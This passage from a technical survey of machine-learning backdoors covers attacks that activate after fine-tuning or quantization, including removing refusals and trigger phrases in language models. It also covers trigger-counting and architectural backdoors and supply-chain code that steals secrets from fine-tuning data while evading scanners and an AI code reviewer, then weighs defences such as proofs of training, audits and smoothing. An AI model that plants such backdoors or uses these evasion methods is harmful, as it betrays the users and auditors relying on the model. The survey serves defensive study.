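The attack also worked when the adversary and the user had different collections of aerial photographs. The trigger moved 87% of images from other classes into the target class for ResNet-50 and 49% for CLIP. But when the adversary prepared the backdoor with photographs of house numbers and the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the rate fell from 45% to 0.04%, although both datasets had the same ten classes.

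Dormant Backdoor's near-perfect results are probably due in part to the light fine-tuning in its main tests. Comparing the two attacks directly under full retraining would help settle how much an adversary needs to know.

Dormant Backdoor passed all seven detectors that its designers tried. They explain that these detectors look for a working backdoor, and this one doesn't work until the user fine-tunes the model. That explanation no longer applies after fine-tuning, when the user could run the detectors again. The paper reports only one result per detector, so it doesn't show whether a second check would help.

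Jin and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on five models before and after fine-tuning. It flagged none before and one after, and for that one it identified the wrong classes. Pruning a fine-tuned model cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 20%, but accuracy fell from 93% to 62%. When the defender trained the model further to restore its accuracy, the attack's success rate rose to 48%. CLIP-Inspector, a newer detector built for CLIP, flagged all five backdoored CLIP models and reduced the success rate to about 2%. Dormant Backdoor also targets CLIP, but CLIP-Inspector was not among the seven detectors it evaded.

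### Fine-tuning a language model

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, applied the same idea to small language models. One of their attacks makes a model advertise a product. The altered models did so in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning, and in 11% to 65% after users fine-tuned them on code, mathematics or medical questions. When users fine-tuned them on a fourth dataset, of general instructions, the rate stayed below 1%. The adversary had simulated fine-tuning on that same kind of data, so using data similar to the user's doesn't guarantee that the attack will work.

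Another attack removes a model's refusals when the user fine-tunes it. An altered model with 3 billion parameters complied with 3% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 56% to 95% afterwards, depending on the dataset. But fine-tuning weakens refusals in ordinary models too. The unaltered model's compliance rose from 4% to between 11% and 43%, so the adversary caused only part of the increase.

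These attacks have no trigger. Everyone who uses the fine-tuned model sees the advertisements, and anyone can get the harmful answers. The adversary may profit, but it has no secret key that lets it do what others can't. Ordinary tests after fine-tuning should also reveal such frequent misbehaviour, but they could miss a backdoor with a secret trigger.

### Compression that switches the backdoor on

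Quantization makes a model smaller by rounding each weight to one of a limited set of values. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many models therefore have the same quantized version, and some of them may behave quite differently from it.

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) used quantization to activate backdoors in image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 9% to 29% of images at full precision and on 96% to 100% after the user reduced the weights to 4 bits.

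*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) studies translation models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. The adversary first trains a model to mistranslate, then retrains it to translate correctly while keeping every weight within the range that quantization rounds to the same value as before. Quantization therefore undoes the retraining, and the mistranslations return. When translating synthetic military messages from English into Ukrainian, the models never confused friend and enemy at full precision, but did so in up to 85% of cases after quantization.

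Dardini and colleagues also prove that two models that behave differently can have the same quantized version, so a test at full precision can't certify the quantized model. The user can still test the quantized model directly, so the proof doesn't show that the backdoor is undetectable.

The adversary also has to guess how the user will quantize the model. An insider may know the method, but an outsider can only target common ones. *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) makes this guess less important by preparing a model for many changes at once. Training adds random noise to the weights to imitate rounding, and uses similar approximations to imitate pruning and merging, which combines the weights of several models.

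The researchers tested 156 combinations of four language models, three kinds of bad behaviour and 13 ways of transforming a model. The bad behaviour appeared at most 6% of the time before any transformation, and at least 20% of the time afterwards in 137 of the combinations. One of the three behaviours is a backdoor with a trigger phrase that makes the model answer in Chinese. In the two models they studied most closely, the phrase worked 0% and 3% of the time before quantization. After five types of 4-bit quantization, it worked 78% to 96% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 38% to 96% in Qwen3-4B. Without the phrase, the quantized models almost never answered in Chinese.

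The user's choices still affect how often the backdoor works. In one series of tests, the backdoor was supposed to make the model mention a certain company. Its success rate after 4-bit quantization ranged from 16% to 95%, depending on the sample texts the user supplied to the quantization program. After 8-bit quantization, which changes the weights much less, the success rate was only 3%.

Zhan and colleagues urge users to test models in the form they will run. This should expose a model that refuses too little or advertises to everyone. But if a secret phrase triggers the backdoor, users still have to find that phrase.

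But unlike buyers in many of the earlier scenarios, the user also has a version of the model that behaves well. *ReQOR* (2026) proposes using this full-precision model as a reference for repairing the quantized one. This requires the backdoor to be inactive at full precision and the user to keep both versions. The user also has to trust the rounding software, because some attacks tamper with the quantization process itself, as *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) notes.

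### Waiting for the trigger to appear often enough

A backdoor can also stay inactive after the user has finished preparing the model. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a module, absent from ordinary text classifiers, that counts how often the trigger has appeared and forces the target answer once the count reaches a threshold. The adversary must control the finished model's structure, for example while packaging it for distribution.

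They tested the attack on BERT, an older language model, with four text classification datasets and a threshold of 500 triggers. The attack almost never worked below 400 triggers and succeeded occasionally between 400 and 500. After activation it worked 98.7% to 100% of the time, and accuracy on clean text was less than 1 percentage point below that of a clean model. The success rate is high because the active module is designed to add so much to the target's score that the rest of the network hardly affects the output.

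Four published defences reduced the attack's success rate after activation by at most 2.3 percentage points on one dataset. They look for an immediate reaction to a trigger or for unusual examples in the training data, and none checks whether the model contains a counter. Ding and colleagues concede that manual inspection might find the added module.

They also call the attack "provably stealthy" during the waiting period, but they assume that the backdoored and clean models behave almost identically, which is what they need to prove. They also ignore the visible change to the structure. In their calculation for a tester who tries many triggered inputs, they wrongly assume that each attempt has the same small, independent chance of exposing the backdoor. At 0.1% per attempt, the chance of missing it 500 times in a row would be about 61%. But each attempt raises the count, so a tester who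 used the right trigger 500 times would activate the backdoor.

By default, the count returns to zero whenever the user reloads the model. A service that restarts often enough might never reach the threshold.

The delay is meant to let the adversary use everyday words as triggers. A backdoor that reacted to "the" immediately would ruin the model's accuracy, which would expose the attack. However, the experiments use rare strings such as "cf" and "bb". With a common word, the errors would become obvious soon after activation, so the attack would suit an adversary who needs the model to fail only once, at a particular time.

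### Backdoors in the architecture

The counting module is one of a wider class of backdoors built into a network's architecture. The adversary supplies the network's definition and includes a trigger detector with its own path to the output. The detector is made of ordinary operations and needs no trainable weights. According to Ding and colleagues, *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a backdoor can provably survive any change to the weights.

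Gradient descent doesn't change the signature check of Goldwasser and colleagues because its gradients are zero. An architectural detector has no trainable parameters, so it remains even if the user discards all the supplied weights and trains the network from scratch.

The proof shows that the backdoor persists, but someone who reads the network's definition could still find it. A user who knows which architecture to expect can compare its definition with the supplied one. If the extra part has no weights, the user may also be able to remove the detector by loading the supplied weights into a trusted copy of the standard architecture.

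### Stealing the data used for fine-tuning

An adversary may be more interested in the user's data than in the model's answers. Suppose the bank fine-tunes a language model on its correspondence, using computers with no internet connection, and then lets customers use the model. No data leaves the bank during training, but the model may memorise some of it and repeat it to a customer who enters the right prompt.

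In *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), Feng and Tramèr prepared pretrained weights so that models fine-tuned from them would leak the user's data. In a later type of attack, the adversary trains a model to memorise what follows certain opening words, then tries likely openings on the finished model. This can work for ordinary sentences, but it is less likely to recover passwords and access keys, because they are random strings that appear rarely and don't follow predictable words.

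*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that steals secrets in a user's fine-tuning data through the program code that comes with some models. The user runs this code to load the model, and it stays active during fine-tuning. The code detects text that looks like a secret and makes the model memorise it together with a query that will retrieve it. The adversary can't see the training data or send anything over the network during fine-tuning. Once the model is in service, the adversary only sends queries and reads the answers, which include a check value that helps separate real secrets from invented ones.

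The researchers planted artificial secrets in three datasets, where the secrets made up about 0.37% of the text. They then fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They counted a recovery only if both the secret and its check value were completely correct.

| Task | Approximate number of planted secrets | Secrets recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 170 | 98.38% |
| Answering medical questions | 400 | 100% |
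| Summarising emails | 850 | 99.08% |

Two attacks that alter only the weights recovered none of the secrets in the code-writing test. The model's scores on its intended tasks fell by less than 3%. The code also hides its effect on the training loss, the error measure users normally watch, so the loss curve looks ordinary. Training took about 14% longer, which a user might not notice without a clean run for comparison. The attack has limited capacity, and recovery dropped sharply at about twice the normal number of secrets.

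Four automatic scanners failed to detect the attack, including one that examines weight files, where the attack leaves no trace. Gemini 3 Pro, an AI system, reviewed the code 20 times. Its reviews noted oddities but described them as unusual engineering or redundant data handling, and none mentioned a backdoor or data theft. The suspicious operations are still in the code, however, and Li, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced auditor might recognise them and that the attack is easier to see than one hidden entirely in the weights.

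Anyone who downloads the published code and understands it could also derive the retrieval queries and use them on the bank's model. The adversary's power is therefore exclusive only until someone else works out what the code does.

A filter on the model's answers let through 23% of answers containing plain secrets, and 94% when the attack disguised the secrets with a simple encoding. Differentially private training reduced recovery to zero in the experiments, although the paper's abstract lists it among the defences that the attack can bypass. This method limits how much any single example can affect the model and adds random noise to each update. Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that the noise would often also prevent the model from learning its intended task.

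## Defences that do not need to find the backdoor

A bank that can't find a backdoor may still be able to remove something the backdoor depends on. It can choose the random numbers itself, demand proof of how Snoogle trained the model, or avoid relying on the model's answer to any single application. None of these defences works against every backdoor described so far.

### Securing the random numbers

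The collision backdoor and both random-feature backdoors require Snoogle to control the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to take this control away:

- The bank supplies the random numbers as part of the training input.
- Snoogle proves that it sampled them correctly.
- Several servers, at least one of them honest, toss coins together to produce them.

The bank could send Snoogle a short random seed, which an agreed generator expands into all the random numbers that training needs. The bank then has to check that Snoogle used them. This is easy for these three backdoors, because training never changes the layer that contains the secret. The bank can regenerate that layer from the seed and compare it with the one in Snoogle's model. For the layer with 100 rows and 4,000 columns, that means comparing only 400,000 numbers.

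If Snoogle draws the random numbers, showing them to the bank proves little, because honest sampling can produce any matrix of numbers. Snoogle has to prove where the numbers came from, for example by showing that it used the agreed generator and a seed it couldn't choose. If it could choose the seed, it could train a thousand models and deliver the one that happens to approve a particular customer.

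To toss a coin jointly, each server picks a bit and publishes a commitment, a sealed record that the others can't read and the server can't change. Once all the commitments are public, the servers open them. The result is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even, so the bits 1, 0 and 1 give 0. If at least one server picks its bit at random, the result is random whatever the others do. A malicious server could still block an unfavourable result by refusing to open its bit, so the servers also need a rule for refusals.

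All three methods assume that the bank knows which procedure Snoogle should follow. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the methods only help a client who buys computing power, and they leave for future work the case where the trainer also supplies the expertise. In that case, Snoogle writes the procedure. It could plant a secret in a fixed first layer that it says "has worked well in earlier projects", or design an architecture with a signature check. It could then use the bank's random numbers as agreed and still deliver a backdoored model.

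Nor do trustworthy random numbers stop Snoogle from poisoning the data or editing the weights after training.

### Proofs of training

A proof of training shows that every update in the run followed from the agreed data, random numbers and procedure, so Snoogle can't edit the weights afterwards without invalidating the proof. The proof can also be zero-knowledge, which lets Snoogle keep the weights and data private.

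*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work. Snoogle writes the computation as equations and commits to all the values in them. Many of these equations come from matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a sum of products. The verifier can check a claimed sum of a billion terms without adding them up. It sends about 30 random challenges, each of which halves the number of remaining terms, and a false total would almost certainly fail the final check.

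The verifier does little work, but the prover has to process every intermediate value. According to Xia and colleagues, proving a single LoRA step for a model with 7 billion parameters allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The job fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU only because the program handles the layers one at a time.

VeriLoRA reportedly takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one LoRA step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 or 31.2 seconds, depending on how many trainable parameters are added. For full training, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes per step for Kaizen, a system tested on the image classifier VGG-11. The table's last column multiplies these times by 10,000 steps. The comparison is rough because the systems ran on different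 hardware with different settings.

| System | What it proves | Time per step | Time for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Full training of VGG-11 | about 15 minutes | about 104 days |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA fine-tuning, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds | 14–29 days |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA fine-tuning, model size not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds | 2–4 days |

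Checking a proof takes far less computation than producing one. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a laptop verified one step in 7.6 milliseconds and a combined proof of 10,000 steps in 132 milliseconds. A bank with almost no computing power could therefore check the proof, but it would have to pay for Snoogle's extra work. Liang and colleagues consider proving every training step of a large language model impractical with current techniques.

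Their own proof takes less computation because it doesn't cover the training. The trainer commits to the finished weights before the auditor picks the test texts, so the trainer can't adapt the model to the test. The trainer then proves the model's score on those texts. For the main operations, this took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one on texts without the trigger, so this proof doesn't stop any of the backdoors described so far.

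If the bank fixes the procedure, the data and the random numbers, a full proof of training rules out the random-number backdoors, the signature check and the edited image classifiers. It also rules out models that Snoogle has prepared to misbehave after fine-tuning or compression, because their weights come from a different procedure.

A backdoor in the training data would remain. If the bank collects its training text from the web and 250 of the documents are poisoned, the proof will correctly show that the model was trained on them. Proofs of LoRA fine-tuning also don't verify the original model, so a backdoor in a downloaded model would remain too. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured first convert the model to whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic, so the bank should run that converted version, not another model with the same name.

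### Cheaper checks on the training run

Trusted hardware can certify a computation much faster, but the bank then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the protected software environment. The bank can also hire several providers to do the same work and investigate if their results differ. Xia and colleagues note that this needs only one honest provider, although the machines' results have to be reproducible.

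In a replay check, Snoogle saves the weights at regular intervals, and the bank repeats some of the steps between saves. Repeating only a few steps takes little compute, but the guarantee is statistical rather than cryptographic. If Snoogle tampers with 50 randomly chosen steps and the bank replays a tenth of all steps, the bank has about a 0.5% chance of missing all 50. If Snoogle tampers with only one step, which is enough to swap in edited weights, the bank has a 90% chance of missing it.

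Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, try to make sparse checks more effective by dividing training among many trainers. At each step, the model's owner picks one trainer to update the model. Honest updates gradually weaken any backdoor, an effect they call absorption. The owner also audits a random tenth of the steps, rejects any bad updates it finds, and reduces the chance of picking the trainer responsible again.

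In this model, an attacker needs $\tau$ malicious steps to install the backdoor, which survives at most $\pi$ honest steps in a row. With no audits and equal numbers of honest and malicious trainers, a backdoor with $\tau = 5$ and $\pi = 10$ is active more than 99% of the time in the long run. With $\tau = 10$ and $\pi = 5$, it is active 98% of the time if partial progress survives an honest step, but only 11% if one honest step erases that progress. Honest trainers alone are therefore a weak defence when half of the community is malicious.

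In the experiment, 100 trainers, half of them malicious, updated a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 over 10,000 steps. The malicious trainers added a small patch to 30% of the images in their batches. The first column of results gives the share of triggered images that the backdoor caused the model to misclassify.

| Setting | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single trainer | 99.80% | 79.65% | 184.89 s |
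| Many trainers, no audits | 99.52% | 80.09% | 184.71 s |
| Many trainers, 10% of steps audited | 7.20% | 80.06% | 192.54 s |

The simulated audits added only 5.17 seconds, or 2.76%, to the training time. Seddik and colleagues modelled them on an earlier replay method, *PoTS* (2025), and assumed that an audit takes 30% as long as a training step and catches 90% of malicious updates.

The size of the drop is hard to explain from the stated settings. Auditing a tenth of the steps with a 90% detection rate blocks only 9% of malicious updates, so most of the benefit must come from the penalties, which cut the offender's selection weight by 20% after each detection. Over 10,000 steps, the owner should expect at most 450 detections, or nine for each malicious trainer. The malicious trainers' average weight would still be at least 0.13 times its starting value, and they would carry out at least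 about 12% of the steps.

For this attack, the researchers estimated $\tau = 2$ and $\pi = 27$, and their formulas then imply that the backdoor would still be active at least about 70% of the time. Perhaps the simulation penalised the malicious trainers as a group, or the backdoor faded faster than estimated. In shorter runs of 1,000 steps with the same audits, the attack remained almost fully successful when half the trainers were malicious.

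The scheme also assumes that attackers don't know when training will end. Otherwise they could wait and poison the last few steps, leaving no time for honest updates to absorb the poison. The attackers in this study can only replace data. An attacker who returned edited weights might need only one step, and the audit would miss that step 91% of the time. If Snoogle is the only trainer, there are no honest updates to remove the edit. Even if honest trainers also contribute, their updates might not remove it, since some of the edited image classifiers described earlier kept their backdoors through 20 rounds of fine-tuning.

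### Randomized smoothing

The remaining defences work on the finished model, whoever trained it. Randomized smoothing runs the model on several copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averages the outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this makes the averaged outputs for nearby inputs similar, even if an adversary produced the model, and that a constant number of queries is enough.

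Suppose the bank averages the classifier's answers over all requested amounts within 1,000 of the real one, with $+1$ for approval and $-1$ for rejection. The ranges for 20,000 and 20,013 are almost identical, so the two averages can differ by at most $26/2000$, or 0.013. Changing the last two digits can therefore change the decision only if the average was already very close to zero. But if the trigger adds 5,000 to the amount, the ranges don't overlap and the averages can be completely different.

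The noise therefore has to be considerably larger than the trigger, and the bank has to know how large the trigger can be. More noise also blurs real differences between applications. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof that the model stays accurate assumes that the true answers vary smoothly, although the bank can also measure the loss of accuracy. If Snoogle knows the noise level, it can make its triggers larger.

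Smoothing would stop the basic signature backdoor, because the noise it adds to the last digits destroys the signature. But Goldwasser and colleagues note that Snoogle could protect the signature with an error-correcting code, so that it can still be recovered as long as the noise is much smaller than the trigger.

Averaging the classifier's answers over noisy versions of an application would not stop the Fourier backdoor. The backdoor's key also reverses the answer for practically every noisy version, so the average reverses too, however much noise the bank adds. With enough noise, the averages with and without the key both approach zero, but then the classifier no longer distinguishes good applications from bad ones.

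Collisions survive averaging for a similar reason. Adding the collision key to any noisy input leaves the model's output almost unchanged, so the average output barely changes either.

The trigger for the edited image classifiers changes each pixel by up to 24 brightness levels. On a 32 by 32 colour image with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, this pattern can have a Euclidean length of 5.2. Even if a defence added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the full brightness range, the total variation distance between the noisy clean and triggered images would be 0.99, where 1 means perfectly distinguishable. Such noise might disrupt the trigger in practice, but the proof would guarantee almost nothing and the images would be unrecognisable.

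An attacker can also corrupt the model's answers across an entire region of inputs. If Snoogle wants a particular customer to get a loan, it can make the model approve every application close to his, so averaging the answers near his application still gives an approval. This hardly changes the model's overall accuracy. According to *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), an attacker can even defeat smoothing by poisoning an honest trainer's data.

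### Asking about other inputs

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem by querying the model at random points across the whole input space. Their method builds on self-correction, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s to get reliable answers from programs with occasional errors.

Suppose a program should compute $f(x) = 7x$, with arithmetic that wraps around at 100, but its maker has rigged it to return 50 for $x = 13$ instead of the correct 91. The user picks a random number $u$, say 58, and asks for $f(u) = f(58)$ and $f(u + 13) = f(71)$. The answers are 6 and 97, and subtracting the first from the second gives 91, the correct value of $f(13)$, without the user ever asking about 13. Each query on its own is uniformly random, so if the maker has rigged 1% of inputs, the chance that either query hits a rigged input is at most 2%. Repeating this with new values of $u$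 and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

The method removes a backdoor's effect without checking whether there is a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. The bank also needs no examples of triggers, whereas Kaneko's defender uses such examples to reconstruct the trigger rule.

### What counts as removing a backdoor

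A backdoor here means a malicious choice among accurate models. Many functions may fit the true labels equally well on average, and the adversary, Snoogle, picks one that makes errors where they are useful to it. The defence replaces Snoogle's choice with a "canonical" function that depends only on the true labels, not on Snoogle's model.

A secure mitigator receives any model with average error at most $\varepsilon_0$ and must return a model with average error at most $\varepsilon_1$ whose distribution is almost the same as the canonical distribution. In the strongest version, the total variation distance between the two distributions must be negligible. A weaker version, for models that predict numbers, only requires every answer to be within some distance $\delta$ of the canonical answer, except with negligible probability. A global mitigator returns a whole model, while a local one returns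 the answer for a single input.

The bank can test the model's average accuracy on labeled examples, so it doesn't have to trust Snoogle. But it must know something about the true labels, such as that they nearly follow a linear rule. The defence must also use fewer resources than training a new model; otherwise the bank could just train its own.

### From exact arithmetic to real numbers

Suppose the model sets a credit limit and the true rule is half the customer's income plus 2, with both in thousands. Snoogle has rigged the model to give 100 to a customer with an income of 40, who should get 22. The bank instead asks the model about incomes of 60 and 80, gets 32 and 42, and extends the line through those points back to 40, which gives 22. The bank repeats this with other incomes and takes the median of the results.

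With many input fields, the bank picks two random applications that lie on a straight line with the real one. Each must look uniformly random by itself, because Snoogle's model only has to be accurate on uniformly random applications. Points picked evenly along the line wouldn't look uniformly random. Half of the points spread evenly along a radius of a 20-dimensional ball lie within half the radius of the centre, but only about one in a million uniformly random points in the ball do.

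The two applications are therefore usually far from the real one and relatively close to each other. Extending a line a long way from two nearby points magnifies their errors, here by a factor proportional to the number of fields $n$. To guarantee an answer within $\delta$ of the true label, the theorem requires most of the model's answers to be within $\delta/20n$ of theirs. With 20 fields, guaranteeing an answer to within 1,000 euros requires a model that is usually accurate to within 2.50 euros.

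Snoogle can still choose exactly where the answer falls within the guaranteed range. A second method prevents systematic bias if the noise in the true labels is not malicious. It compares the model's answers with fresh labeled examples, estimates the bias Snoogle introduced and subtracts it. The error then grows somewhat more slowly than $n$.

### Which rules it covers

The table lists the main cases. All of them assume that inputs are spread uniformly over a known region.

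| True labels close to | What the bank gets | Fresh labeled examples | Queries to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear rule | One answer | None | Independent of $n$ |
| A polynomial of degree $d$ | One answer | None | Proportional to $d$ |
| A "Fourier-heavy" rule on yes/no inputs | A whole model | Some, but the number doesn't grow with $n$ | Polynomial in $n$ |

Learning a linear rule from scratch would take a number of examples proportional to $n$, and learning a polynomial of degree $d$ would take about $n^d$. For polynomials, the errors can grow by a factor on the order of $(nd^2)^d$. With 20 fields and degree 2, this factor is 6,400 even without the hidden constants.

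To understand the last row, write yes as $+1$ and no as $-1$. Every rule on such inputs is then a weighted sum of products of input entries. For example, a rule that approves an application if at least two of three conditions hold is

$$h(x) = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3.$$

A rule is $\tau$-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least $\tau$ in absolute value (here $\tau$ is a weight, not a number of steps). In this example, $\tau$ is $1/2$. The bank first queries Snoogle's model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which efficiently finds the products with large weights. If the application has 100 fields, the algorithm can find the four products above among $2^{100}$ possibilities. The bank then discards Snoogle's weights and estimates new ones from its own labeled examples.

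Snoogle can't hide an important product or add a false one without making the model noticeably less accurate. The bank takes only the list of products from the model, and this list is almost certainly the same for every sufficiently accurate model. The resulting model therefore meets the strongest version of the definition. In this example, Snoogle's model may be wrong on at most $(\tau/12)^2$, or about 0.17%, of applications.

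This class includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. For rules of degree up to $\log n$, the defence runs in polynomial time. No known method learns these rules from random examples alone in polynomial time, and researchers conjecture that none exists.

### What backdoor removal leaves out

For rules in these classes, the defence works against any backdoor that changes the model's answers, including a signature check, an obfuscated circuit and the Fourier backdoor. The defence only queries the model, so hiding the backdoor in the weights doesn't help Snoogle. It also works when Snoogle chooses the triggered application, a case that the voting defence of Christiano and colleagues doesn't cover.

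The accuracy and uniform inputs they require seriously limit these defences. Real loan applications are far from uniform, and nobody has shown that the labels of photographs or the next words in a text follow rules of these kinds. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day protect real models.

They also explain why no method of this type can work for all data. Suppose Snoogle is honest and its model always gives the true label. The bank must then learn the rule by choosing inputs and asking for their labels. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that, without assumptions about the inputs, such queries give essentially no advantage over random labeled examples, so the bank could do about as well by training its own model.

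The definition also doesn't fit Bogdanov and colleagues' collision backdoor in an embedding model, because an embedding has no true label that the bank could use to correct it.

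## Which adversaries are realistic in outsourced training and model sharing

All the constructions described so far assume that an adversary has access to some part of the training process or to the finished model. Snoogle has this access because the bank hired it. A stranger who uploads a model or posts text on the web has less access, and the bank can check on each of these adversaries in different ways.

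### Attacker capabilities in the NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning as report AI 100-2. For models that classify or predict, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition, list six attacker capabilities:

- **Training data control:** the attacker inserts or changes training examples.
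- **Model control:** the attacker changes the model's parameters.
- **Source code control:** the attacker changes the training program, including its random number generator or any third-party library it uses.
- **Testing data control:** the attacker changes the inputs that the finished model receives.
- **Query access:** the attacker sends inputs to the model and sees the outputs.
- **Label limit:** the attacker can change training examples but not their labels.

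The random-number backdoors fall under source code control, and the edited image classifiers fall under model control. Label limit is a restriction on the attacker, who cannot control the training labels. Kaneko's poisoning attacker has almost the opposite restriction, because the trigger rule may affect the model only through labels.

An attacker who has planted a backdoor still needs control over testing data to put the trigger in the model's input. Loan applicants have this control because they write their own applications. If a company uses the model only on its own records, the attacker may have no way to submit a trigger.

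For generative models, the taxonomy lists four capabilities: training data control, model control, query access and resource control. Resource control means changing documents or web pages that the model reads while it runs, so an adversary can deliver a trigger without being the model's user. This second list does not include source code control, so it has no exact entry for a trainer who tampers with a language model's random numbers, although such a trainer could exist.

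In this taxonomy, "white-box" describes what the attacker knows, not what the detector can see.

### Who controls which channel

The table matches six parties to these capabilities and to the routes by which they could install a backdoor.

| Party | NIST capabilities | Installation channels | What the buyer can inspect | Original for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted training service | Training data, model and source code control | All | All delivered files | None, unless the buyer repeats the training |
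| Uploader to a model repository | Training data, model and source code control | All | All published files | Sometimes, if the model is a version of another public model |
| Someone who alters a file in transit or storage | Model control, and control of any code in the file | Weights, architecture, code | All received files | The publisher's copy |
| Data contributor | Training data control, sometimes with a label limit | Training data | The finished model, but rarely the data | None for the model, sometimes an older copy of the data |
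| Insider at a developer | Whatever the job provides | One or several | The finished model | Possibly weights that the developer saved earlier |
| Provider that serves the model through an interface | Training data, model and source code control | All, plus software around the model | Answers only | None |

A contracted training service has the most control of any party that hands over a model, but the bank can set conditions before it pays. It can fix the architecture, supply the random seed or demand a proof of training. It also knows whom to sue. A service with many customers could lose them all if one backdoor were discovered, so it has a strong reason to want an undetectable one.

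Someone who uploads a model accepts no conditions from the people who download it. Choudhary and colleagues point out that users have to judge an uploaded model from its parameters alone, because they can't see how it was trained. However, the uploader usually doesn't know who will download the model or how they will use it.

If the uploader claims to have fine-tuned a public model, the user can compare its weights with the original's, but a difference is little evidence of tampering because honest fine-tuning also changes the weights. It is easier to check a claim that the model was only converted or compressed, because the user can often repeat the process and compare the results.

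Uploaders can often run code on the user's computer too. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most-liked large text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run code that comes with the model. They also cite a 2026 study that found more than 45,000 repositories with such code across five platforms. Many developers in that study wrongly believed that the setting for running this code only gives access to descriptive information about the model. No platform isolated the code from the rest of the user's system. Only Hugging Face scanned for security problems automatically, and its scans didn't cover the code that defines the model's architecture.

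Someone who alters a file after publication can also plant the collision backdoor. In a wide layer, the correction to each weight is so small that the later layers should still work without retraining. A buyer who has only the altered file would find the backdoor very hard to detect. A buyer who also has the publisher's copy would immediately see that the files differ and could discard the altered one without knowing what the change does, so cryptographic undetectability doesn't help the adversary in that case.

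Data contributors have the least direct control. Vassilev and colleagues note that some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy one of the listed domains and replace its contents. The publisher can protect users by including a checksum for each file. The attacker may not need to replace much, as the experiments with 250 poisoned documents showed.

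Tampering with the random numbers suits an insider with only brief access to a training run fairly well, because it leaves no poisoned documents or extra layers behind. But in both the collision and Fourier constructions, the program that draws the numbers uses the key. A developer who keeps the exact code and can repeat the run can therefore find both the tampering and the key.

Someone who planted the same program in a popular open-source library could reach many trainers at once, but anyone who read the library's source code could learn the key and use every backdoor the program had installed.

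Random numbers can also affect networks without a frozen random layer. Dropout, a common training method, switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step. In Dropout Attack, which Vassilev and colleagues cite as an example of supply-chain poisoning, the adversary manipulates these choices to make the model perform worse on certain classes. The attack needs no trigger and, unlike the cryptographic constructions, gives nobody a secret key to use later.

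A provider that serves the model only through an interface can put a backdoor in an ordinary program that runs in front of the model, without touching the weights. The program checks each input for a password and, when it finds one, returns whatever answer the provider has chosen. The bank sees only the answers, so even the simple checksum backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues would be hidden well enough. The provider can also replace the model after the bank has tested it. White-box undetectability would matter mainly to an insider who wanted to hide a backdoor from the provider itself.

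### Documented incidents

Most of the documented incidents in these sources involve malicious code or misleading package names. These should be distinguished from backdoors in the weights, because security companies sometimes call all three "model backdoors".

*Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article by Verma and Patel for the security company Trend Micro, cites a study by the software company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of over a million models on Hugging Face, or at most about one in 2,500. The figure doesn't include backdoors in weights, and it doesn't show how many people downloaded the malicious models or were harmed by them.

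The usual problem is the file format. Python's pickle format, for instance, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python runs them when it loads the file. Without changing the model's predictions, an attacker can add an instruction that opens a connection to the attacker's computer. Some platforms also package models in containers, which hold the weights and the programs needed to run them, and an attacker can add a script that steals passwords when the container starts. A format that stores only numbers would prevent the first attack but not the second.

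Names are another weak point. In 2022, attackers used a package called "torchtriton" to collect information about PyTorch users' systems and send it out. Verma and Patel attribute the incident to a look-alike name and to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package because it has the same name as the intended one. Impersonating a model publisher would work in a similar way. If a user mistypes a name by one letter, or if someone else has taken over a name its first owner gave up, the user may download the wrong model even though nobody broke into the repository. The torchtriton incident involved a software package, so it isn't evidence that attackers have used model names this way.

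There are also real cases of data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues list three:

- Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down within 24 hours, after users had poisoned it through their conversations.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.
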